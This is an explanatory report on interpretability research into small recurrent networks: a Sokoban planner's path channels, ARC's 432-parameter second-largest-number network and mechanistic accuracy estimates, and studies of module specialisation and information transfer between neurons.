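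At the second stage, both routes are complete and both directions are active at b2. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, while each channel excites itself, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains. In the level Taufeeque and colleagues studied, only "down" remained by the second time step because its channels excite themselves slightly more strongly. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so a plan for later can persist.

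The player has to stand at b1 to push the box down. An agent-down channel copies the box-down channel one square higher, and the agent-movement channels also find a route from the player to the box. The grid-next-action channels pick out the move at the player's current square, and the pooled channels repeat it across the board, where the final layers read it. After the push, the encoder's response to the new position cancels the activation at b2, which removes the completed move from the plan.

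### Backing out of a dead end

The same kernels also remove paths that lead nowhere. Suppose three squares in a row have an activation of 1 and the wall beyond them stays at −1. At each pass, every square takes the average of its own activation and that of the next square towards the wall. After one pass the three activations are (1, 1, 0), then (1, 0.5, −0.5), then (0.75, 0, −0.75). The negative value moves back along the path through a connection that would otherwise carry a positive one.

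Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn left. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path went up, and the competition between directions suppressed the left branch. The path then hit a wall, turned left and hit another wall.

At the second wall, the box-right channel became strongly negative. This negative value spread back towards the junction and weakened the upward path until the left turn could become active. By the tenth time step, the new path had met the path growing from the box, and the network had a correct plan for the level. When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall.

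They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step and a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. But a positive neighbour would also strengthen the path through the ordinary extension kernels, so setting the neighbour to zero would be a cleaner test of whether the negative signal causes the loss.

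Because the strength of the activations determines which path survives, Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, the part of a planning program that estimates how good a plan is. In slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call them only "sort of a value function". The activations don't record the length of a path, although the network loses reward with every step. In one test, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from the target. The network chose the longer one because it reached the target with a stronger activation. Normally the shorter route wins because paths grow one square at a time, so it reaches the target first.

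In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not compare competing plans, partly because their probes detected no sign of a plan's value. Examining channels separately later showed two routes active at once, which a probe that picks one direction for each square can easily miss.

### Testing the labels and the weights

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from the network's games and changed the activations in one group of channels in a way that should make the network choose a different move. They counted an attempt as a success if they could produce any of the alternative moves this way.

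| What the researchers changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7 |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Box direction found by a probe | 82.5 |
| Agent direction found by a probe | 20.7 |

The first two results are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The result for the box-movement channels is more informative, because these channels affect moves only through several further stages. The agent-movement channels matter mainly when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included other moments.

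For boxes, the labelled channels did only slightly better than the probe from the 2024 study. The success rates also come from lenient scoring. When the 2024 study counted every alternative direction separately, including pushes that would obviously ruin the level, the box probe's success rate was 49.3%.

A second test showed that the network carries its plan from step to step mostly in the path channels. The researchers removed a group of channels' memory by replacing their activations at each step with those of a network that had just started and had seen only the previous board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random set of 37 path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

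These tests support the labels for groups of channels more strongly than for single channels. To show that the channels for one direction are specialised by this report's definition, researchers would have to ablate them and check that this mainly impairs pushes in that direction. Removing one channel might have little effect, since each direction has three to six box-movement channels. Some of this duplication is useful because the network can extend a path by one square in each layer, so having channels in several layers lets the path grow faster.

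Taufeeque and colleagues also used the account of the weights to fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where paths faded before they reached their destination. They multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2 to strengthen the extension of paths. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 (the original failed beyond 15 × 15) and a version of the dead-end level up to 40 × 40. For boards that differed in size from the training boards, they replaced the final layers with a simpler readout. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4, the plan in the 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop and could no longer back out.

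Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, also developed short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most had clear inhibition between directions. The researchers labelled channels in these networks automatically, based on whether each channel predicted a type of move well enough. The same method found 31 box-movement channels in the original network, where the researchers had found 20 by hand, so the exact counts depend on the criterion.

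### Channels and behaviour without an explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 21 unlabelled channels "not very useful" in one place, but elsewhere report that their activations sometimes matter and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. Their notes on individual channels include guesses such as "some box-left-moves?". They believe that the unlabelled channels affect the player's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. Accurate prediction doesn't rule out another route, but the pooled-next-action channels control the next move almost perfectly, so any other route could have little effect at the output.

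The memory test gives only a rough idea of how much the unlabelled channels matter. The 10.5% drop came from removing the memory of all 37 non-path channels, including those with labels. The test also left intact any calculation that those channels complete within one step.

The researchers also can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does partway through a route to save walking. Its paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle that seems irrelevant, can also change the network's plan, and not always for the better.

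## A 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number

Gaps like these also occur in networks thousands of times smaller than the network with 1.29 million parameters. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest they studied in depth has 432, and they understand only part of it.

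The networks studied at greatest length each read a list of numbers, one per step, and report the position of the second largest. For the list 1, 3, 2, the right answer is the third position. Each is a plain ReLU network without biases. After the last number, the readout weights turn the hidden state into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The readout receives only the last hidden state, so that state has to contain the position of the second-largest number, however long ago the number arrived. The numbers in the test lists are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

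| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy after training (%) | Accuracy with handmade weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5 | 99.99 |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3 | 99 (with 22 neurons) |

The last column gives the accuracy of networks whose weights the researchers chose themselves, using what they had learned from the trained ones.

### Two networks small enough to explain

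With two numbers, the second largest is simply the smaller one. The handmade network finds it with two neurons, a and b:

a(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − a(t) + b(t))

b(t+1) = ReLU(−x(t) + a(t) − b(t))

Neurons a and b both start at zero. After the first number, p, neuron a is ReLU(p) and neuron b is ReLU(−p), so a − b equals p. After the second number, q, neuron a is ReLU(q − p) and neuron b is ReLU(p − q), so a is active only if the second number is larger, and b only if the first is. The score for the first position is a − b, and the score for the second is b − a. For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0 and the scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position.

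The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the values differ. The researchers rescaled its neurons to make the input weights 1 and −1, then showed that the difference between its two scores is always c₁p − c₂q, where c₁ and c₂ are positive and depend on which neurons are active. This divides the plane of possible pairs (p, q) into six wedges. In four of them, which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer very slightly off the line p = q.

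The boundary is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, or 1/2,048 of a radian in total, out of a full circle of 2π radians. The network should therefore be wrong on about one list in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate the researchers measured.

A figure like this is a mechanistic estimate, meaning the researchers deduced it from the weights instead of counting mistakes on examples. Counting would have taken tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

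The 32-parameter network has so many regions that checking every one would not count as a good explanation. The researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, one of which needed more computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of testing the network on random lists. They think this is more or less a full explanation, but they are less sure of it than of their explanation of the smaller network.

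The 432-parameter network has too many regions to check. Each of its 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, and the number of combinations that can occur grows exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers therefore tried to work out what individual neurons do.

### Five functions derived from the weights

After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 receive no strong connections from any of the other 14 neurons. Their own weights are close to 0, 1 or −1, which gives

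h₂ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄)

h₄ ← ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄)

The right-hand sides use h₂ and h₄ from the previous step, whose sum is s = h₂ + h₄. Activations can't be negative after ReLU, so the first line copies the old s into neuron 2. Neuron 4 becomes x − s if the new number x is larger than s, and zero otherwise. The new sum is s + ReLU(x − s), which equals the larger of s and x. Since s starts at zero, it is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

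Neuron 2 thus holds the running maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. With the inputs 1, 3, 2, the pair (h₂, h₄) takes the values (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0). Each neuron has a clear meaning, but the variable that the rest of this circuit uses most is their sum, the current maximum.

Neurons 6 and 7 receive strong input only from neurons 2 and 4 and from the new number:

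h₆ ← ReLU(h₂ − x)

h₇ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x)

Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number is below the running maximum. Neuron 6 uses only h₂, which doesn't yet include the previous number, so it holds how far the latest number is below the maximum the list would have without the previous number.

Neuron 1 extends the idea by one more step:

h₁ ← ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x)

On the right-hand side, h₇ is the full maximum minus the latest number, and h₆ is the maximum omitting one number, minus the latest number. Subtracting one from the other cancels the latest number. Adding the result to h₂ + h₄ replaces the full maximum with the maximum that omits one number. Another number has arrived by the time neuron 1 holds the result, so the omitted number is now two places before the latest.

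The table follows all five neurons through the list 1, 3, 2, −1, using the idealised weights.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the last row, neurons 6 and 7 are equal, so leaving out the 2 doesn't change the maximum. Neuron 1 is lower than neuron 7 by 1, so leaving out the 3 lowers the maximum by 1. The largest number is therefore 3, and the second largest is 2.

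Leaving a number out of a list changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The handmade network with 22 neurons computes the maximum for each of the ten possible omissions. These maxima don't show where the second-largest number was, because the lists 5, 4, 1, 2 and 5, 1, 4, 2 both give 4, 5, 5, 5. Some other part of the hidden state has to record its position.

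The five functions would be hard to find from recordings of activity. In the idealised circuit, neurons 6 and 7 end at the same value on about 90% of random lists, because they differ only when the ninth of the ten numbers is the largest. A researcher who compared their activations might mistake neuron 6 for a copy of neuron 7, although neuron 6 is useful because of the cases in which they differ.

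### Why the derivation stalls

The five neurons were easy to analyse because each has few strong incoming connections. According to the Alignment Research Center, most of the other 11 are more densely connected. A formula for one of them would contain many terms, many of which would need their own formulas.

The handmade network shows that maxima that each leave out one number can solve the task, but the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. An exact match is impossible anyway, because the trained network has six fewer neurons.

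Approximation errors are another obstacle, since even the five neurons' weights are only close to 0, 1 and −1. Suppose that neuron 2 kept only 98% of the sum at each step. If the first number were 2 and the next eight were all smaller, the stored maximum would shrink to 1.70 before the tenth arrived. A tenth number of 1.8 would then be treated as a new maximum. An error of this size matters because the second largest of ten random numbers exceeds the third by only about 0.35 on average. Neuron 1 combines the errors of four other neurons, and the formulas for more complex neurons would accumulate more.

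It is also unclear whether training reliably produces these five functions. The collection includes other networks of the same design. The researchers expect the standard one to be fairly similar to the network they studied, but they have not analysed it.

### What two readers found

Two readers took up the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*, and both relied much more on activations. One of them modelled the total input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive through the recurrent weights:

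recurrent input to neuron n ≈ aₙ(δ) M + bₙ(δ) max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest so far, and δ is the number of steps since M arrived. The reader fitted the coefficients a and b separately for each neuron and each value of δ. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these inputs (R² = 0.992), though nearer 95% for some subsets.

The formulas derived from the weights have the same form. As long as M is positive, neuron 7's recurrent input is M, whatever δ is. Neuron 6's is max(S, 0) if the largest number has just arrived, and M otherwise. Neuron 1's is max(S, 0) if the largest number arrived one step before the latest, and M otherwise. The two approaches therefore support each other for these three neurons. The fit also describes neuron 8, which is not among the five with a published derivation.

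Even a fit with an R² of 0.992 can miss something important, because the unexplained part has a standard deviation about 9% as large as the input's, enough to change the result of a close comparison. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, had not looked at ten of the neurons, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

Martin Keane studied the whole network, simplifying its input by setting all but the two largest numbers in each list to zero. The network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must come from interference by the other eight numbers.

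Keane then used the neurons' behaviour and the recurrent weights to sort them into comparators, wave neurons, bridge neurons and three special cases (2, 4 and 9). The grouping is provisional, but parts of it agree with the derivation. Neurons 2 and 4 together hold the running maximum, and Keane found that neuron 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with that maximum, as its formula implies.

Which comparators were zero also depended on the order of the two largest numbers and the gap between them. When the largest came first, each possible gap produced a different combination of zeros. When it came second, all the comparators were zero. The derived formulas reproduce part of this pattern. The table shows the three neurons when the later of the two numbers arrives, with all other numbers set to zero.

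| Order of the two numbers | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second largest arrives one step after the largest | Active | Silent | Active |
| Second largest arrives two steps after the largest | Active | Active | Silent |
| Second largest arrives three or more steps after the largest | Active | Active | Active |
| Largest arrives after the second largest | Silent | Silent | Silent |

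These neurons therefore record something about position as well as size. They can't tell a gap of three from a gap of four, so if every gap has its own pattern, other comparators must distinguish those two.

### A spiral shared by many neurons

In a later comment, Keane described how the network might turn this information into an answer. In this account, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the readout weights convert its angle into scores for the ten positions.

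A clock hand that turns 36° at every step is a simple model of this. If it points to 0° when the second-largest number arrives, it points to 108° three steps later. If the readout weights for each position point along the matching angle, the correct position gets a score of cos 0° = 1 and its two neighbours get cos 36°, or about 0.81. Two directions in the hidden state are therefore enough to distinguish ten positions, but neighbouring positions have similar scores, so a small disturbance can change the answer.

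The main spiral has the same shape whether the largest or the second-largest number comes first. To choose between their two positions, the network needs another signal, which Keane identified as a shift in the final hidden state:

h(largest first) − h(second largest first) ≈ f(m) − f(s)

Here m and s are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers, and f gives a vector for each position. The shift is about a quarter as large as the main spiral. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the shift lowers the score of the earlier position and raises that of the later one. It has the opposite effect when the second-largest number comes first.

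The shift also traces an approximate spiral, in nearly the same few dimensions as the main one. Keane compared the two spirals' main directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The shift's strongest direction had a cosine of 0.92 with the main spiral's second-strongest, and its second-strongest had a cosine of 0.67 with the main spiral's strongest. Removing one of these directions would therefore probably disrupt both signals, so the method that separated tasks in tanh networks might not work here.

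If Keane is right, a few neurons in this small network hold quantities that a short formula can describe, such as the previous maximum, but the position of the answer depends on a pattern across many neurons and can't be read from any single neuron's activation.

### What it means that almost every neuron is needed

Keane also found that nearly every ablation greatly reduced the network's accuracy. In the larger language models described earlier, by contrast, removing the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs barely affected the classifier, and only two of the 1,300 neurons in the English LSTM consistently reduced agreement accuracy to chance when ablated alone. The 16-neuron network apparently has almost no spare capacity. Size explains some of the difference, since each neuron is a much larger share of the smaller network.

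The result is strong evidence against redundancy but weak evidence about specialisation, because the network has only one task, so ablation can't show whether a neuron matters for some tasks and not others. A chain of 16 specialists would fail if any of them were missing, but so might a network in which every neuron contributed to every signal.

The derived circuit shows how a neuron with a narrow function can be indispensable. If neuron 4 is held at zero, neuron 2 also stays at zero, because its only new information comes from neuron 4. The running maximum is lost, and neurons 1, 6 and 7 all become ReLU(−x), which depends only on the latest number. Ablating neuron 4 destroys five functions, although its own function is only to compute how far a new maximum exceeds the old one. The amount of damage reflects how much of the circuit is downstream of the neuron rather than how many functions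 the neuron has.

The damage may also depend on the replacement value. By the end of a random list, neuron 2 should hold the maximum of the first nine numbers, which averages about 1.5. It is zero only if all nine are negative, which happens on one list in 512. Setting it to zero would therefore nearly always put the network in a state that doesn't fit the rest of the list. Keane's summary of the ablations doesn't include the replacement value or the damage from each neuron, so it is hard to know how much of the damage came from this mismatch.

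A better test would measure mistakes separately for different kinds of list. Researchers could replace neuron 6's activation with neuron 7's at the last step only. In the idealised circuit, this changes nothing unless the ninth number is the largest, which happens on one list in ten. If nearly all the real network's extra mistakes were on those lists, neuron 6 would count as specialised in a much stronger sense than its overall importance can show. Keane found that the network behaves differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first, so researchers could also measure the damage from each ablation separately for each order.

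### Explaining a network by predicting its accuracy

The Alignment Research Center holds that an explanation should produce a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, which is a stricter standard than labelling neurons correctly. A very crude estimate, which requires no analysis, is that the network will be 10% accurate because it chooses among ten positions. The researchers use two measures to judge whether an estimate is better than that.

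One measure judges a mechanistic estimate by its error and the amount of computation it needs, with random sampling as the benchmark. Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, since √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002. Each list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole test takes about 29 million, which is very little for a computer. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate would have to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. The researchers would consider matching sampling on the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough.

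A single estimate of the network's accuracy could be right by luck, and a method that always output "95.3%" would be exactly right for this network. The researchers therefore propose adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, then averaging a method's squared error over many noisy copies. Using networks from separate training runs would be a better test but would take more compute.

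The other measure, surprise accounting, counts in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. A check that would succeed half the time by chance counts as one bit, and one that would succeed one time in 2,048 counts as 11. If the network's actual accuracy is still surprising given the estimate, that adds more bits. The explanation of the 10-parameter network needs these checks:

| Check | Bits |
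|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

An explanation counts as a full understanding only if it has no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, training supplies 40 bits if it finds a network as good as the best of 2⁴⁰ random ones. The Alignment Research Center considers 40 bits plausible for the 10-parameter network, since training probably had to make the two coefficients nearly equal. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, so the standard is less precise than the total suggests.

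Surprise accounting rules out explanations that only list everything a network does. The bits of optimisation can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights, or 13,824 bits for 432 weights of 32 bits each. A region-by-region check of a deep network could need far more bits than that, so it would not count as understanding even if it gave the network's exact accuracy.

The five derived functions don't yet count as an estimate by either measure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a general reason why studying neurons one at a time is insufficient. A neuron's behaviour is simple once the preceding activations are known, but it is correlated with the behaviour of other neurons. The network's accuracy depends on how often particular combinations of activations occur, so an estimate has to include those correlations.

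After Keane described the spiral, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised the same issue by asking whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Under the rule behind this request, as Winer describes it, one may not assume in a mechanistic argument that two neurons' activations are correlated in general because they are correlated on 100 samples. The Center wants to be able to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic even when testing has shown no such behaviour, and an argument based on samples could miss that behaviour for the same reason that testing did.

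Such a deduction can be made for neurons 4 and 7. Before ReLU, neuron 4's input is x − (h₂ + h₄) and neuron 7's is (h₂ + h₄) − x. One is always the negative of the other, so the two neurons can never be active together. At the last step, neuron 4 is active only if the tenth number is positive and the largest in the list, which happens on just under 10% of lists, and neuron 7 is active on the rest. These figures follow from the idealised weights and the distribution of the inputs, and running the network would give similar figures. Estimating accuracy requires the same kind of calculation for all 16 neurons, with their real weights.

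### Attempts since January 2026

Keane's next analysis followed from a useful property of ReLU networks. Once it is clear which neurons are active at a given step, that step becomes linear, because ReLU just keeps the active neurons and deletes the rest. Keane found that the sequence of active neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. This makes it possible to multiply all the remaining steps together into a single matrix:

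h(final) = Φ h(arrival), with Φ = D_k W … D₂ W D₁ W

Here h(arrival) is the hidden state just after the later of the two largest numbers arrives, W holds the recurrent weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every silent one. There is a different Φ for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two numbers can occupy.

The matrices differed according to which number came first. The size of the largest eigenvalue, a rough guide to whether activity grows or shrinks, was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second. The effect on the scores was simple in both cases, with three combinations of neurons accounting for 94% to 98% of the variation when the largest number came first, and one combination accounting for 87% to 93% when it came second.

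This explanation uses the weights much more directly than the description of the spiral did. But Keane's formula covers only lists with two non-zero numbers, on which the network makes no mistakes, so the formula alone would imply an accuracy of 100%, not 95.3%. Explaining the 4.7% error rate would require including the other eight numbers and predicting how often they change which neurons are active or reverse the order of two close scores.

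Later in 2026, Hilton could recall no specific work on these networks in the previous six months except the readers' comments. Hilton called the progress "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to being solved.

The Alignment Research Center has made more progress on untrained networks. Its work follows from the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) conjectures, roughly, that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a trained network, the method may also use advice about the network's structure. By June 2026, the organisation had a method that beat sampling for wide, non-recurrent networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) develops methods for several mathematical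 problems that also have random rather than learned parameters. Training has not given these systems any functions, so the methods avoid much of what makes the 432-parameter network difficult.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for better methods, again for random networks. Hilton said that a contest on trained networks would be harder to design because contestants could train a predictor on many networks in advance, and that predictor would probably beat methods that analyse how each network works. The contest's first main phase raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32 because the existing methods scale poorly with depth. Depth is a problem for recurrent networks too, since ten steps are equivalent to ten layers that share weights.

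In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues studied a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. They found methods that do so for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle and the challenge for the 432-parameter network require only that an estimate match sampling, so the counterexample does not refute the principle.

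## Connected modules that do not specialise

A researcher can look for groups of neurons when single neurons are hard to analyse, as most are in the 432-parameter network. Neurons in a structural module, a densely connected group, seem likely to share a function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this in recurrent networks small enough that they could set the number of connections exactly. They found that two modules can have nearly separate wiring and still show only weak specialisation.

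### Two digits and one shared bit

Each network had two modules of 25 neurons. Every neuron connected to all the others in its module, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules were present. In the main experiment, each module saw its own image of a handwritten digit and had its own readout, and the module with the highest output score decided the network's answer. The network ran for two to five steps with the images present throughout.

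The correct answer was one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can recognise its own digit without help, and needs only one bit of information from the other module, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. The task is therefore close to ideal for a division of labour.

To describe how modular the wiring was, Béna and Goodman used the score Q, a standard measure in studies of brain connections. Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share that would fall there if the connections were random but each neuron kept the same number of them:

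Q = (1/M) Σ (A(i, j) − P(i, j)), summed over pairs of neurons in the same module.

M is the total number of connections, A(i, j) is 1 if neurons i and j are connected and 0 if not, and P(i, j) is the probability of a connection between them in the random network.

For two modules of n neurons, there are 2n² connections inside the modules (counting each neuron's connection to itself) and 2pn² between them. The share inside is 2n² / (2n² + 2pn²) = 1/(1 + p). With two equal modules, random wiring would put half the connections inside. So

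Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they have no connection. At p = 0.1, Q is 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41.

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 62 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Even at a Q of 0.41, which sounds very modular, 62 connections run in each direction between the modules, and each can carry a continuous value at every step. Identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits, so the connections have more than enough capacity to transmit the digit's identity.

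### Three measures of specialisation

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- For probing, they froze the network and trained a new classifier to name one of the digits from one module's state. A specialised module should reveal its own digit but not the other.
- For ablation, they trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules' states, then blanked out one module. This should harm recognition of only one digit.
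- For correlation, they compared a module's states across pairs of examples that had one digit in common. The states of a specialised module should be much more alike when its own digit is the same.

They rescaled each result so that 0 meant no relation between module and digit and 1 meant a perfect one. A module's specialisation is its rescaled score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is half the difference between its two modules' specialisations. Suppose each module can be used to identify its own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 50% of the time, when guessing would be right 10% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.44, so the modules' specialisations are 0.5 and −0.5, and the network's is 0.5.

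All three measures were low over most of the range of Q, including at values above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum. The rise is sharp partly because going from 62 connections to one changes Q by less than 0.09, so a large change in how much the modules can communicate takes up a small part of the scale. The change in specialisation looks more gradual when plotted against p on a logarithmic scale.

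The networks with the fewest connections were also poor at the task, with an accuracy of only about 60%. A network could reach 60% without any communication between its modules by recognising both digits and always giving the answer that is correct when one is odd and the other even. That answer is right for half of all pairs, and also for the tenth of pairs in which the digits are identical. The most specialised modules may therefore have barely cooperated.

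The three measures agree, but they all detect what a module's state contains, and none tests whether the network uses it. Even the ablation removes a module only from the inputs to a new readout, much as Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from a classifier. A module could hold the other module's digit and score as unspecialised without using that digit. The results show that sparse wiring doesn't confine information to one module, but they don't show that both modules perform the same function.

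### What encourages specialisation

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the paths into and out of them.

| Change | Effect on specialisation | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| The two digits are often the same | Lower | Either digit reveals a lot about the other |
| The modules read letters from two separate sets | Higher | Learning to recognise one set helps less with the other |
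| Fewer neurons or fewer connections between modules | Higher | A module can't process or send everything |
| Both modules see both digits | Lower | Neither module depends on the other for information |
| A layer of five neurons before the readout | Higher | The modules have to do more of the work themselves |
| Separate readouts instead of a shared one | Lower | One module often makes all the decisions |

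Which of these factors matters most depends on the input each module receives. When each module receives only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules matters most, because information about the other digit can only arrive through them. Module size matters most when both modules receive both digits, and they specialise once they are too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

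The last row of the table also shows a limitation of the measures. With separate readouts, one module often ends up making every decision, so it needs information about both digits and looks unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are different functions, but measures based on which digit a module represents can't detect that difference.

Other work supports the general finding. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, notes that a modular design does not guarantee specialised modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowered accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Modules did specialise when training rewarded the network for sending each input to few modules and different inputs to different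 modules.

### Specialisation that changes from step to step

A recurrent module can also be specialised at one time step and not at the next, even though its weights stay the same. Béna and Goodman measured this in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout.

With unchanging images and many connections, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. The modules already had all the available information, so further exchange added little. When the researchers added new noise to the images at every step, each step provided new evidence about the digits, and specialisation kept falling.

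In another test, both inputs began as pure noise and each digit appeared at a random time. After only the first digit had appeared, both the module receiving it and the other module, which had nothing else to represent, began to specialise in it. When the second digit appeared, each module shifted towards specialising in its own digit, and then specialisation declined as the modules exchanged information. These changes happened faster with 100 connections between the modules than with one or ten.

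A single score for a module therefore averages over states that may differ greatly. The short-distance number neurons in the English LSTM behaved similarly, since they encoded the subject's number until another noun replaced it.

### Information that moves between neurons

In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) asked which individual neurons carry information from input to output at each moment. They trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 12 neurons each on two tasks. In one, the network received three yes-or-no values at different times and had to output them after a delay. In the other, it received input showing a moving block and later had to output the block's size, direction and brightness.

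For any set of neurons R, with the remaining neurons called 0, they calculated

I(R) = H(X_in; X_out; Y_R | Y_0).

This is the information that the input, the output and the neurons in R share and that the remaining neurons don't contain. The researchers started with all 12 neurons and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lost the least information, rather than testing every possible set. This takes fewer than 80 calculations. They did this separately for each fact and each time step.

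The measure does not handle redundancy well. Suppose two neurons store the same fact. Once one is removed from R, the other has no information that the neurons outside R lack, so the neuron removed first gets all the credit.

To check the rankings, Hintze and colleagues set groups of neurons to zero just after the last fact had arrived. Silencing the neurons that ranked highest for a fact harmed the report of that fact more than the reports of the other two. The damage usually affected other facts too, because most facts were spread over several neurons and many neurons carried more than one fact. A single neuron can carry two facts if, for example, its sign encodes brightness and its distance from zero encodes size.

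In the GRUs and LSTMs, a fact settled after about three steps and then stayed in the same neurons, whereas in the plain networks it often moved from neuron to neuron. For example, if two neurons hold facts A and B and swap values at every step, each is perfectly specialised at any given moment but responds to both facts when averaged over time. Silencing one of them destroys A or B depending on the step, so the timing of an ablation can determine which function a neuron appears to have.

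Hintze and colleagues treat this movement as characteristic of plain recurrent networks, but their results suggest that training matters too. Plain networks kept facts in the same neurons much more when the delay varied between one and five steps during training. A likely reason is that the readout weights are the same at every step. If the answer is always due after three steps, the facts only have to be in the right neurons at that step. If the delay varies, the same weights have to work at all five steps, and the easiest solution is to keep the facts in the same neurons throughout.

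### Separating activity before weights

Béna and Goodman separated the wiring and looked for separate functions. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) reversed this approach in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization* by dividing a network's neurons into two equal groups and training the groups' activity to be independent, without restricting the connections between them.

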